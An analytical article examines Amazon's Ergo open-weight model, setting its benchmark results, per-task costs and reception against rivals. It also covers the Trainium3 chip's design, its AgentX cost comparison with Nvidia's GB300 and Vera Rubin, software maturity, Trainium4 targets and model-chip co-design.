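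Ergo's rivals have adopted similar ideas. vLLM, a project that makes widely used software for running models, describes several examples. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention, which examines a limited number of earlier tokens chosen from anywhere in the text. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, uses attention residuals, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. In Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, several layers share one set of stored keys and values.

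It is hard to say whether Ergo's cautious design hurt its performance. It beats Inkling 2 Small on every coding test Amazon reported, but it uses 55 billion parameters per token and Inkling uses 17 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about architecture. A team releasing its first model also has good reason to avoid novelty, because when a training run with five new ideas goes wrong, it may take weeks to find out which one caused the problem.

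### The benchmark results

Amazon published results for Ergo on twelve tests. Five are scored by pass@1, the percentage of tasks a model completes on its first attempt, and the others use different scales, such as grades against a rubric. Three of the tests are FMR's own and use real tasks from Amazon's businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. Amazon kept the data from these three out of Ergo's training. The other nine tests are public. Amazon ran ten of the twelve tests itself and took the other two scores from independent leaderboards.

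| Test | Kind of task | Who ran Ergo | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Software engineering, held out | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Very long tasks, held out | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality | Quality of code, held out | Amazon | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | Coding, public | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding, public | Amazon | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
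| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding, public | Amazon | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | Coding, public | Amazon | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research, public | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| FrontierML | Machine learning, public | Amazon | 24.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work, public | Independent | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Professional work, public | Amazon | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
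| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | Professional work, public | Independent | 1,615 | 1,672 | 1,797 |

Amazon correctly says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks. Its claim that Ergo is the best open-weight model on the held-out tests calls for more caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests but loses to it on all three of Amazon's. Kimi's developers may have tuned it to public tests, making it look stronger there than on Amazon's new tasks, or Amazon's tasks may suit Ergo. FMR could have kept every task out of the training data and still used the scores to decide which version of the model to release, and its engineers presumably had Amazon's kind of work in mind throughout development. The two independent scores favor Kimi, though neither comes from a coding test.

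In independent testing, Ergo narrowly beat both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 68.5, on AutomationBench-AA. On Briefcase-AA, which uses Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, Ergo beat GPT-6 Astra by 45 points but trailed Opus 5.5 by 182. Under the usual Elo formula, a 182-point gap means a judge would prefer Ergo's work to that of Opus 5.5 about a quarter of the time.

Ergo does worse on GDPval-AA, where it ranks sixth among the eight open-weight models. But the test no longer separates strong models well, since nearly all the models score between 82 and 91 and Anthropic's powerful Fable 5.2 scores below Ergo.

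### The gap with the best closed models

Ergo leads Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 19.9 on AI SWE and by 39.6 on Ultra Long Horizon. DeepSWE and AI SWE both measure software engineering, so seeing only one of those results would mislead a reader about the other.

Public tests may overstate Ergo's ability. Tasks and solutions from a public benchmark can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. Held-out tasks prevent the first problem and reduce the second. Some outside evidence also suggests that public tests can inflate scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also dropped some tests and made others harder, so the use of private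 questions or answers may account for only part of the change.

Amazon's other results make the suspicion less convincing in Ergo's case. Ergo also trails Opus 5.5 by a wide margin on three of the four public coding tests, all except DeepSWE. Opus 5.5 scores about twice as high on FrontierSWE v2 and nearly three times as high on ProgramBench. If training on public tests were the main explanation, Ergo should have done well on those three too.

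The two tests seem to separate generations of models more than open models from closed ones. Ergo scores 8.8 points lower on AI SWE than on DeepSWE, and Kimi 19.3 points lower, but two older closed models also score lower, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13.9 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 19.3. Apart from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scores only about 4% on both, only the newest closed models do better on AI SWE than on DeepSWE. Good models also score closer together on DeepSWE, where Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 are only 11 points apart, than on AI SWE, where they are 44 points apart. Most likely, AI SWE requires abilities that the latest closed models have and Ergo mostly lacks.

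The difference grows on very long tasks because mistakes accumulate. If an Ultra Long Horizon task were like three and a half AI SWE tasks in a row, all of which had to succeed, Ergo would finish 23% of them (0.654^3.5) and Opus 5.5 would finish 57% (0.853^3.5). Amazon measured 20.5% and 60.1%. The same calculation predicts 47% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 44.9%. The calculation is crude, but it shows how a 20-point gap on ordinary tasks can become a 40-point gap on long ones even if Ergo has no special weakness in long work.

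The model greatly underestimates Fable 5.2, which should have finished 43% and actually finished 72.6%. Fable may be better at noticing and recovering from its own mistakes, so that an early error doesn't ruin the whole task. For a company that wants an agent to work unattended for hours, this ability would matter more than a few points on DeepSWE.

### Tests since the launch

Three days after Ergo's release, EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported the model's first results on the Agent Arena Index. The index combines users' experience with data on whether models completed their tasks, drawn from millions of sessions across all the models. It has no fixed set of questions.

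Ergo scored 1,108, ranking first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall. It led Inkling 2 Small by just four points, and Inkling remained ahead in general chat. The result narrowly supports Amazon's more modest claim that Ergo is the best American open-weight model for agents, but not the impression from FMR's own tests that it leads all open-weight models. A ranking from the first few days can still change considerably as more people use the model.

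Amazon's results don't include FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the AI coding company Cognition that Artificial Analysis now uses in its index. The test grades code changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them. A score on it would be a useful check on Amazon's Code Quality results, since Amazon had no part in choosing the tasks.

### What a task costs

Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. Input that the system has recently processed costs only $0.03 per million tokens, according to TrustList. This discount matters a great deal for agents because they work in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test, and the software resends the whole history of the task to the model at each step. Most of this input is identical to the previous step's, so Bedrock can reuse the stored keys and values.

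Take a task with 0.2 million new input tokens, 1.8 million cached ones and 0.05 million output tokens:

- New input: 0.2 × $1 = $0.20
- Cached input: 1.8 × $0.03 = $0.054
- Output: 0.05 × $3 = $0.15

The total is about $0.40. Without the discount, the same task would cost $2.15.

Amazon's average for AI SWE was $1.41 per task, three and a half times as much. Tasks that used three and a half times as many tokens of each kind would cost that much. So would tasks of the same length with worse caching, if about 1.24 million of the 2 million input tokens were new. Agent Arena lists a median of $0.28 per task. A few very long tasks can raise an average sharply without changing the median much, and Agent Arena's users may also have set easier work. Customers planning a budget would do better to measure their own tasks than to rely on any of these figures.

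According to Gillin, DeSantis said at the launch that Ergo's prices were "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities" and that "this isn't a promotion". Amazon's measurements don't support the price comparison for Ergo's closest open-weight rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi cost $1.58 per AI SWE task, and Ergo was only about 11% cheaper. Ergo also finished sooner, in 14.3 minutes against 21.7. Because Ergo succeeded more often, the difference per completed task was larger, at $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi.

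Amazon compared Ergo's cost with Kimi's, not with that of the closed models. A company that also uses a stronger closed model could give every task to Ergo first and pass on only the failures. If the closed model costs C dollars per task and Ergo fails 34.6% of the time, the average cost per task is 1.41 + 0.346 × C dollars. This is cheaper than using only the closed model if C is more than about $2.16. The company would need a reliable way to spot the failures, such as a good set of automated tests. Otherwise it would have to pay people to check Ergo's work, which could easily cost more than Ergo saves.

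### Reception

In his keynote, which Gillin quotes, DeSantis conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest of the best closed models, but said that it was close and had overtaken the leading models of a few months earlier. Amazon's reported results support the claim about earlier models, since Ergo beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Opus 4.8 on eleven. "Close" is a generous description of the gap with the newest models. It fits the results on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but not those on a test where Opus 5.5 completes three times as many tasks as Ergo.

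Analysts mostly saw Ergo as a way for Amazon to keep competing in AI models. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Herrera that it "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He considered it typical of Amazon, which often makes its own version of something it already sells for others, and thought it was useful because it gave customers a non-Chinese option. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency, and had accepted a step backward to do it. LeMagIT similarly compared Amazon to Microsoft, saying both want their own models that are good enough for their needs and their customers'.

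Companies that help businesses install AI were more positive about Ergo. Chris Jangareddy of the consulting firm Deloitte called it "a step in the right direction" in Millward's report, and Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, a technology services company, said it confirmed where the market was going. Both firms had reasons to welcome Ergo, since they are AWS partners and Deloitte had opened a practice for building on open models in September. Much of Gurunathan's enthusiasm was also for smaller models. Presidio has been testing models with fewer than 100 billion parameters and giving about 50 of its heaviest users laptops powerful enough to run small models locally. Ergo is no use for this work because it has eleven times as many parameters as that 100 billion limit.

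## The chips and how they perform

AWS runs Ergo on Trainium, one of three chip families that Annapurna designs for Amazon. The other two, Nitro and Graviton, do little of the arithmetic in a large model, but every Trainium server contains Nitro cards and many also contain Graviton processors. In September 2026, DeSantis explained the families' origins in a public conversation with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, that Amazon summarized.

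### Nitro, Graviton and Trainium

A cloud company divides one physical server among several customers. Software called a hypervisor gives each customer a virtual server that seems to be theirs alone. But the virtual servers still share parts of the machine, including the processor's caches, which hold recently used data, and the buses that carry data to disks and networks. When one customer's program fills a shared cache, the others' programs slow down because they have to fetch data from slower memory. The hypervisor also uses some processor time.

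Most early EC2 customers had no trouble with virtualization, but some kept asking for the performance of a machine without it. DeSantis's team concluded that this would require new hardware. The resulting system, Nitro, moves the hypervisor's work, along with networking and storage, onto separate cards with their own chips. This leaves the main processor to customers, who no longer compete with AWS's own software for it. Two customers sharing a processor can still compete for its cache.

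AWS and Annapurna developed Nitro together before Amazon bought the company, according to Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips*. Every EC2 server now uses it. Nitro is designed to keep even Amazon's employees from reading customers' data, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. The seventh version, which Garman introduced in December 2026, carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the sixth, and passes messages ten times as fast, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. The faster messaging helps AI customers most, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results.

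Amazon began work on a general-purpose processor around 2016, when the processors it could buy were improving more slowly each year. It had years of data from running its own web services and databases and from helping customers tune their programs. DeSantis said using this data was "the right way to optimize a chip and a system, not microbenchmarks". A microbenchmark is a tiny program that repeats one operation, such as adding numbers. A processor can run one quickly and still be slow at running a database, which spends much of its time waiting for memory.

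DeSantis said the vast majority of workloads on AWS now run faster and more cheaply on Graviton. Amazon says the chip's price-performance is up to 40% better and that 98% of its top EC2 customers use it. Neither figure is very informative, because a customer that runs one small service on Graviton counts toward the 98%, and Amazon sets the rental prices of both Graviton and the competing Intel and AMD servers, so price-performance partly measures Amazon's pricing.

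Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, suited the AI workloads of 2018 to 2021. Large language models had different requirements, which Amazon learned from its largest AI customers and its own researchers and used to design Trainium2 and Trainium3. DeSantis called AI "one of the most interesting hardware design problems" in a long time because the bottleneck keeps changing. Depending on the job, it can be power, the amount of memory, or the speed of reading from memory.

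He expects most AI computing to go to inference, even though Trainium is named for training. Some of this inference is part of training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt a task a huge number of times. He also expects more specialized chips, though not one for every workload. The Trainium3SR system, which adds a second chip for fast answers, is an early example.

### How Trainium3 multiplies

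Multiplying two tables of numbers takes a lot of arithmetic on relatively little data. Each number in the result comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first table by those in a column of the second and adding up the products. If both tables have 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 69 billion multiplications. A chip that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would make 137 billion fetches, although the two tables hold only 34 million numbers.

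AI chips avoid this by working on small square blocks called tiles. With tiles of 128 by 128, the chip uses each number 128 times after fetching it, and the total falls to about 1.1 billion fetches. On Trainium, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Data-moving hardware copies a tile of inputs and a tile of parameters from HBM, the large memory beside the chip, into SRAM, the smaller and faster memory on the chip itself.
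2. The matrix engine multiplies the two tiles.
3. It adds the products to running totals in a separate area of SRAM.
4. When the totals are complete, other engines apply simple functions such as Ergo's ReLU-squared, and the chip keeps the result in SRAM for the next step or copies it back to HBM.

The data-moving hardware fetches the next pair of tiles while the matrix engine works on the current one, so ideally the engine never waits for data.

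Whether the matrix engine has to wait for data depends on how fast the chip computes relative to how fast it reads memory. Trainium3 can do 2.52 petaflops, or 2,520 trillion operations per second, on eight-bit numbers (FP8). It has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read 4.9 terabytes per second from it. The chip can therefore do about 514 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An eight-bit parameter occupies one byte and needs two operations per token, so the chip has to use each parameter it fetches for about 257 tokens to keep the matrix engine busy. A long prompt provides that many. When the model is writing answers for a few dozen users, it has only a few dozen tokens to process at a time, and most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

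*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Trainium3 has 70% more memory bandwidth than Trainium2 with the same number of memory stacks. Amazon achieved this by switching from Samsung's memory, which ran at 5.7 gigabits per second on each connection, to memory from SK Hynix and Micron, which runs at 9.6.

Patel and colleagues also report that Trainium3 is twice as fast as Trainium2 on eight-bit numbers but the same speed on the more precise 16-bit and 32-bit formats. It processes four-bit numbers (FP4) at the same speed as eight-bit ones, so compressing a model from eight bits to four doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but it halves the data to fetch. The chip then needs only about 129 tokens per fetch to stay busy.

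The 4.9 terabytes per second is a maximum, and programs often fall well short of it. Before each copy, the chip has to prepare a descriptor, a short record of where the data is, where it should go and how it is laid out. For a large block, the preparation time hardly matters. But moving 64 kilobytes at full speed takes only about 13 nanoseconds, so with many small copies the memory can sit idle while the chip prepares the next descriptor. Trainium has dedicated hardware for preparing descriptors, and Chen and colleagues found in their own tests that it reaches full memory bandwidth even with small copies, which they say Nvidia's chips can't do.

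### The contrast with an Nvidia GPU

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, instead runs many thousands of threads, each of which is a small sequence of instructions for a few numbers. This suits graphics, where one thread can work out the color of one pixel. It suits matrix multiplication less well, because the threads have to cooperate to load and share a tile.

Nvidia has dealt with this by adding hardware. According to Chen and colleagues, Nvidia's Volta generation added Tensor Cores, which multiply whole tiles. These were so fast that moving data became the bottleneck, so Hopper added a unit that copies tiles between HBM and SRAM. Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300, added a special memory for the running totals. Nvidia GPUs now have close counterparts to most parts of Trainium, but programmers still have to coordinate them with threads.

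Trainium's basic instructions already operate on tiles. The chip has fewer layers between the program and the hardware, and engineers can more easily predict how long an operation will take. Chen and colleagues modeled each unit from first principles before measuring it and concluded that Trainium3 "behaves the way the physics says it should". Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara and the chip's chief architect, Ron Diamant, explained the design to them and checked the experiments. That probably made the measurements more accurate, but it also gave Amazon's engineers a say in how SemiAnalysis tested their chip.

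A GPU is more flexible than Trainium. Researchers can use its threads for calculations that nobody had in mind when Nvidia designed the chip, while a calculation that doesn't fit into tiles can be awkward on Trainium. Chen and colleagues write that Trainium's approach used to make its software "a humongous challenge".

### From a chip to an UltraServer

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so AWS joins Trainium3 chips into an UltraServer, a group whose links are fast enough for the chips to act almost as one machine. The UltraServer has two main versions, each occupying two racks. The totals below are the per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips.

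| | One chip | 64-chip UltraServer | 144-chip UltraServer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit compute | 2.52 petaflops | 161 petaflops | 362 petaflops |
| HBM | 144 gigabytes | 9.2 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 terabytes/s | 314 terabytes/s | 706 terabytes/s |
| Cooling | | Air | Liquid |

Each chip can send about 1.2 terabytes per second to other chips in the UltraServer. It has 144 active connections at 64 gigabits per second each, plus 16 spares in case a cable or switch fails. Only 16 of the active connections lead to the other rack, so engineers try to keep chips that communicate heavily in the same rack. Between UltraServers, data travels over Nitro cards, usually at 200 gigabits per second per chip, about a fiftieth of the speed within one.

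Trainium3 changed the layout of the links between chips. Trainium2's largest server arranged 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid in which each chip connected only to its neighbors, so a message between distant chips could take six hops. That works well for an ordinary transformer, but in a mixture of experts, a token may need experts on any of the chips, and messages pile up on the way. Patel and colleagues say this is why Amazon added switches to most Trainium3 servers. With the first switches, a message takes at most three hops in the 64-chip version and four in the 144-chip version. AWS can later install better switches that connect any two chips in a rack in one hop.

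Nvidia's comparable product is the GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack. 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* notes that one Trainium3 chip has only about half the eight-bit compute of Nvidia's, but that a full UltraServer, which has twice as many chips as the NVL72, narrowly beats it. Amazon would compare less well on four-bit calculations. The GB300 does these about three times as fast as eight-bit ones, according to Nvidia's published specifications, while Trainium3 does both at the same speed.

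Amazon's comparisons with its own earlier chip also need care. AWS said at the launch that a Trainium3 UltraServer had up to 4.4 times the compute of its predecessor, according to NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4*, but the new server has 2.25 times as many chips, so each chip is about twice as fast. Amazon's claim of three times the throughput per chip on one of OpenAI's open-weight models is more useful to a customer. Amazon also says Trainium3 produces over five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, which means much of the improvement comes from something other than the matrix engine's raw speed, such as memory, links and software.

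Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version. It is less dense and has fewer chips, but AWS can put it in data centers that lack liquid cooling, and those were easier to find. Patel and colleagues see the same priorities throughout the design, with Amazon choosing whichever components were cheap and available and planning a version in which technicians can replace a failed switch tray while the server keeps running. On Nvidia's racks, operators have to move all the work elsewhere first.

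### The AgentX test

SemiAnalysis runs a public set of inference tests called InferenceX. The older tests send a model prompts of a fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens, and ask for 1,000 tokens in return. AgentX, which the firm added in August 2026, imitates the work of coding agents. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November.

The test replays recorded coding sessions. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that their team started with 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team replaced the content to protect privacy but kept the pattern in which later requests repeat earlier text. The software sends these requests on their original schedule to the system being tested, with varying numbers of sessions running at once.

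According to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026), the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or 320 input tokens for each output token. In about 44% of the sessions, the agent started sub-agents, which begin with an almost empty history. To do well, a system has to store the keys and values of many long sessions, retrieve them quickly, and handle sudden bursts of new work. Raw arithmetic speed matters less than in the older tests.

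The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, run with the vLLM software. It ran in FP4, so its 744 billion parameters occupied 372 gigabytes, enough to fill most of the memory of three Trainium3 chips. Chen and colleagues label Amazon's system "PDS", the code name of the air-cooled UltraServer with 64 chips, so Amazon got its result without the larger version.

SemiAnalysis plots tokens per dollar against the speed each user gets. Both measures are needed because an operator can always trade one for the other. Serving more users at once produces more tokens per dollar, but each user waits longer for the next token. The speed is a 90th-percentile figure, so only a tenth of users get a slower speed.

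The firm estimates that a very large cloud company pays $1.05 per hour to own and run each Trainium3 chip, compared with $2.31 for the GB300 and $1.50 for AMD's competing MI355X.

### Reconciling 4% and 2.28 times

In this test, Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported a lead of 4% without saying what it measured, but this is almost certainly Trainium3's lead in performance per chip. Under the cost assumptions, a GB300 hour costs 2.31 / 1.05 = 2.2 times as much as a Trainium3 hour. Dividing the 2.28 performance-per-dollar ratio by 2.2 gives a per-chip ratio of about 1.04.

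Faisal gives the ratio at four speeds, and the same division works for all of them:

| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The 4% lead is Trainium3's best result. At the other speeds, Nvidia's chip produced as much or slightly more. Nearly all of Amazon's advantage in this test comes from the price of the hardware.

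The advantage is still real for Amazon, which pays those costs. SemiAnalysis would have to be wrong by about a factor of two to erase it, since the two chips would tie only if a GB300 hour cost between $1.01 and $1.17. AWS decides how much of the saving to pass on to customers who rent the chips, so those customers need to redo the calculation with the prices they pay.

Trainium3 performed nearly the same per chip as the GB300, even though Nvidia's specifications give the GB300 twice as much memory, 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and much faster four-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 must therefore have used a larger share of its capacity. Chen and colleagues credit decisions in the chip's design, such as its data-moving hardware. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis also credited the way Amazon spread the model's experts over many chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts and receives tokens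 for them from many users, so each fetch from memory serves more tokens. This requires the chips to exchange far more data, which the new switches make practical.

Another possibility is that Nvidia's system had room to improve. In August, Quilici and colleagues wrote that they expected Nvidia to optimize the GB300 for this model in the following weeks. On a different model, they had just seen AMD's MI355X match Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on one measure, until an update to vLLM around 21 August put Nvidia ahead. SemiAnalysis called the Trainium3 figures an "official preview" that might change. A similar software update could erase a 4% lead, but it is much less likely to erase a twofold cost advantage.

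### The first token and Vera Rubin

At peak performance, 90% of requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Amazon's Trainium3. If both then generated 250 tokens per second, a typical answer of 444 tokens would take another 1.8 seconds, so a request at the 90th percentile would finish after 3.6 seconds on the GB300 and 6.3 seconds on Trainium3.

Quilici and colleagues consider a delay of 0.2 to 5 seconds normal for agents, so Trainium3 was near the upper end. A programmer watching each step would notice the delay, but it hardly matters for an agent that works overnight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the time to the first token needs work but call Trainium "very competitive" on the total time a request takes.

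Amazon's headline comparison also left out Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues say Trainium3 beat every other chip in performance per dollar "besides Vera Rubin". Faisal reports that, on the same dashboard, Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin showed 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Amazon's figures for Trainium3.

The 3.3 figure may also be for a speed that particularly suits the new hardware. To reach that ratio, a Vera Rubin chip would have to produce more than seven times as many tokens as Trainium3, assuming it costs at least as much to run as a GB300. Trainium3 and the GB300 are roughly equal per chip, and Garman claimed only two and a half times the GB300's inference performance when AWS began renting out Vera Rubin servers on 1 December. Even so, Trainium3's lead is over a generation that Nvidia is already replacing.

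### Software

CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, includes compilers, debugging tools and libraries of tuned routines. Researchers have used it for well over a decade, so an engineer with a problem can usually find someone who has solved it. Patel and colleagues argue that CUDA's advantage comes more from the millions of outside developers who have added to the platform than from Nvidia's engineers. They say Amazon has drawn the same conclusion and is making most of its software open source.

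The AgentX results for AMD show how much software can matter. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's when both ran GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second on the same open-source software. At that speed, AMD's chips would have been less cost-efficient even if they were free, because operators would still have had to pay for power and space. With AMD's own inference software, the same chips beat Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range.

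Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a free library for the Python language. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, called eager mode, so a researcher can stop at any line and look at the numbers. Trainium used to rely on an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which recorded a series of operations, then compiled and ran them together. Users had to insert special commands in their programs to control this, and they couldn't use PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model over many chips. Chen and Patel write that converting existing research code this way drove many people away.

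Amazon's replacement, TorchNeuron, supports PyTorch's eager mode, compiler and standard tools. In theory, a researcher should be able to move a program from an Nvidia chip by changing only the device name, from "cuda" to "neuron". To strengthen the project, AWS hired the engineer who had led similar work on Google's AI chips.

SemiAnalysis's engineers tried the new software on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in October. They found it pleasant to use, ran into a couple of bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem", though improving fast. An experienced team that can call Annapurna's engineers can tolerate that many bugs, but a graduate student would have a harder time because they may not be able to tell whether a mistake is in the chip's software or in their own program.

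A month later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer such a challenge, but their article was about inference, where Trainium was already strong. When the chip launched, Patel and colleagues had pointed out one obstacle to using it for research. Researchers generally want eight processor cores to appear as a single device, but the software could present only one or two that way, and Amazon didn't plan to change this until mid-2026.

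Chen and Patel rate Trainium's software above Nvidia's in one respect, its profiler, which records what each part of the chip is doing. The profiler runs on dedicated hardware and can monitor a program without slowing it down. DeSantis said customers can use it on live workloads. It is most useful to specialists who write their own low-level routines, and Amazon gives them access to every instruction on the chip for this work. Amazon also devotes up to 80,000 processor cores to automatic testing, which should gradually reduce the number of bugs other users encounter.

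### Trainium4

When Amazon previewed Trainium4 in December 2025, it promised six times the four-bit performance of Trainium3, according to The Letter Two's *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available* (2025). A year later, Garman raised that target to ten times. He also raised the memory bandwidth target from four times Trainium3's to five, and kept the memory capacity target at twice Trainium3's. AWS expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers in the second half of 2027.

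These targets work out to a chip with about 25 petaflops of four-bit compute, 288 gigabytes of HBM and nearly 25 terabytes per second of bandwidth. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) adds that the links between chips will be twice as fast and join up to 1,152 chips, eight times as many as now.

The tenfold figure overstates the improvement for most work. It applies to four-bit numbers, which Trainium3 handles no faster than eight-bit ones. If Trainium4 handles four-bit numbers twice as fast as eight-bit ones, as many AI chips do, its gain on eight-bit numbers would be only fivefold. Since compute will grow twice as much as memory bandwidth, Trainium4 will need about 257 tokens per fetch to keep its four-bit arithmetic busy, up from 129 for Trainium3. Training and reading long prompts will benefit most. Writing answers for a few users at a time can't speed up much more than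 memory bandwidth, which will grow about fivefold.

That could still be enough to catch up with Vera Rubin on cost. If Trainium4 produced five times as many tokens as Trainium3, it would match Nvidia's figure of 3.3 times the tokens per dollar as long as a chip-hour cost no more than about $1.59. But Vera Rubin will have been on sale at AWS for at least seven months by then, and its software will have improved too.

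Garman also said Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient. With ten times the compute, the chip would then draw five times as much power, which would be very hard to cool. The two figures probably measure different things, and customers can't estimate Trainium4's running costs from them.

凤凰网 names AI agents as one of the main reasons for the higher targets. AWS had a group of agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel on the chip's power use. In less than a week, they finished work that had previously taken months, and they made a key circuit for training 30% more efficient. This could well have helped with the compute target, since a chip that wastes less power can run faster within the same limit. The agents' work doesn't explain the extra memory bandwidth, which depends mainly on the memory Amazon buys. Patel and colleagues had expected eight stacks of the new HBM4 type to deliver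 four times Trainium3's bandwidth, so Amazon has most likely found faster stacks.

### Graviton5

Graviton5 had become generally available earlier in 2026, according to Amazon, and AWS added several new kinds of server that use it at re:Invent. Dotson lists one that uses the new Nitro cards to reach 600 gigabits per second of networking. Others, with up to 120 terabytes of local storage or up to 3 terabytes of fast memory, are meant for databases, data warehouses, search and chip design, which need to keep large amounts of data close to the processor. In September, DeSantis gave databases and chip design as his two examples of workloads his team had studied closely.

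AI agents have given Amazon a new reason to make general-purpose processors. An agent that fixes a bug runs its model on a Trainium chip or a GPU, but it searches files, compiles the program and runs the tests on a general-purpose processor. A faster AI chip won't speed up those steps, so a company that runs thousands of agents at once also needs many general-purpose processors.

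## Designing models and chips together

The people who design a model and the people who design a chip can each make the other group's work easier or harder. A model with more active parameters needs more memory bandwidth, for example, and a chip with slow links to its neighbors makes a mixture of experts slow. Engineers use the word co-design when the two groups make such choices with each other's needs in view. Co-design is the main argument for putting FMR and Annapurna under DeSantis, and it has three steps:

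1. The people who build a model know what slows it down.
2. Chip designers who find out early enough can remove the obstacle.
3. A manager in charge of both groups can settle the trade-offs between them before either has committed to a design.

### What the argument needs

Chip designers need to know what will slow models down two or three years from now. Model builders measure what slows their current models every day, but they can only guess about future ones. Trainium2's grid of links, for example, turned out to be a poor fit for mixture-of-experts models.

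An in-house model team also adds little if everyone already knows about the obstacle. Engineers throughout the industry knew, for example, that slow memory limited how fast models could write answers, and the start-ups Groq and Cerebras had been selling chips built around SRAM for years before Amazon had one.

A chip has limited space, so speeding up one kind of work usually slows another. Suppose a chip spends 40% of its time reading prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, and 60% writing answers, which is mostly fetching from memory. Its designers could remove a third of its arithmetic capacity to make room for memory that doubles the speed of writing. A job that used to take 100 seconds would then take 90, with 60 for reading and 30 for writing. But if customers start sending longer prompts, and reading takes up 60% of the original chip's time, the same change would lengthen a 100-second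 job to 110 seconds, with 90 for reading and 20 for writing. The designers therefore need a good forecast of how people will use the chip, as well as of the models it will run.

A shared manager matters only where the two groups would otherwise disagree. Researchers tend to judge a model by its benchmark scores, while chip designers care more about the cost of each token. Someone responsible for both can accept a slightly worse score in exchange for a much faster model. DeSantis took roughly this position at re:Invent, where, according to Mzekandaba, he said that the frontier of AI was a combination of a model's capability, speed and cost. This definition suits a company whose model trails the best on capability, but many customers also choose models this way.

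### How long a chip takes

A model team can think of a new design and start training a small version the same day. Chip designers have to settle the overall plan, work out the details, test the design in simulation, send it to a factory and wait months for the first samples. They then check the samples for faults while other engineers finish the servers and software. Google took about 15 months to design and install the first of its TPUs, the AI chips it makes for its own data centers. That was very fast, and the chip was simple by today's standards.

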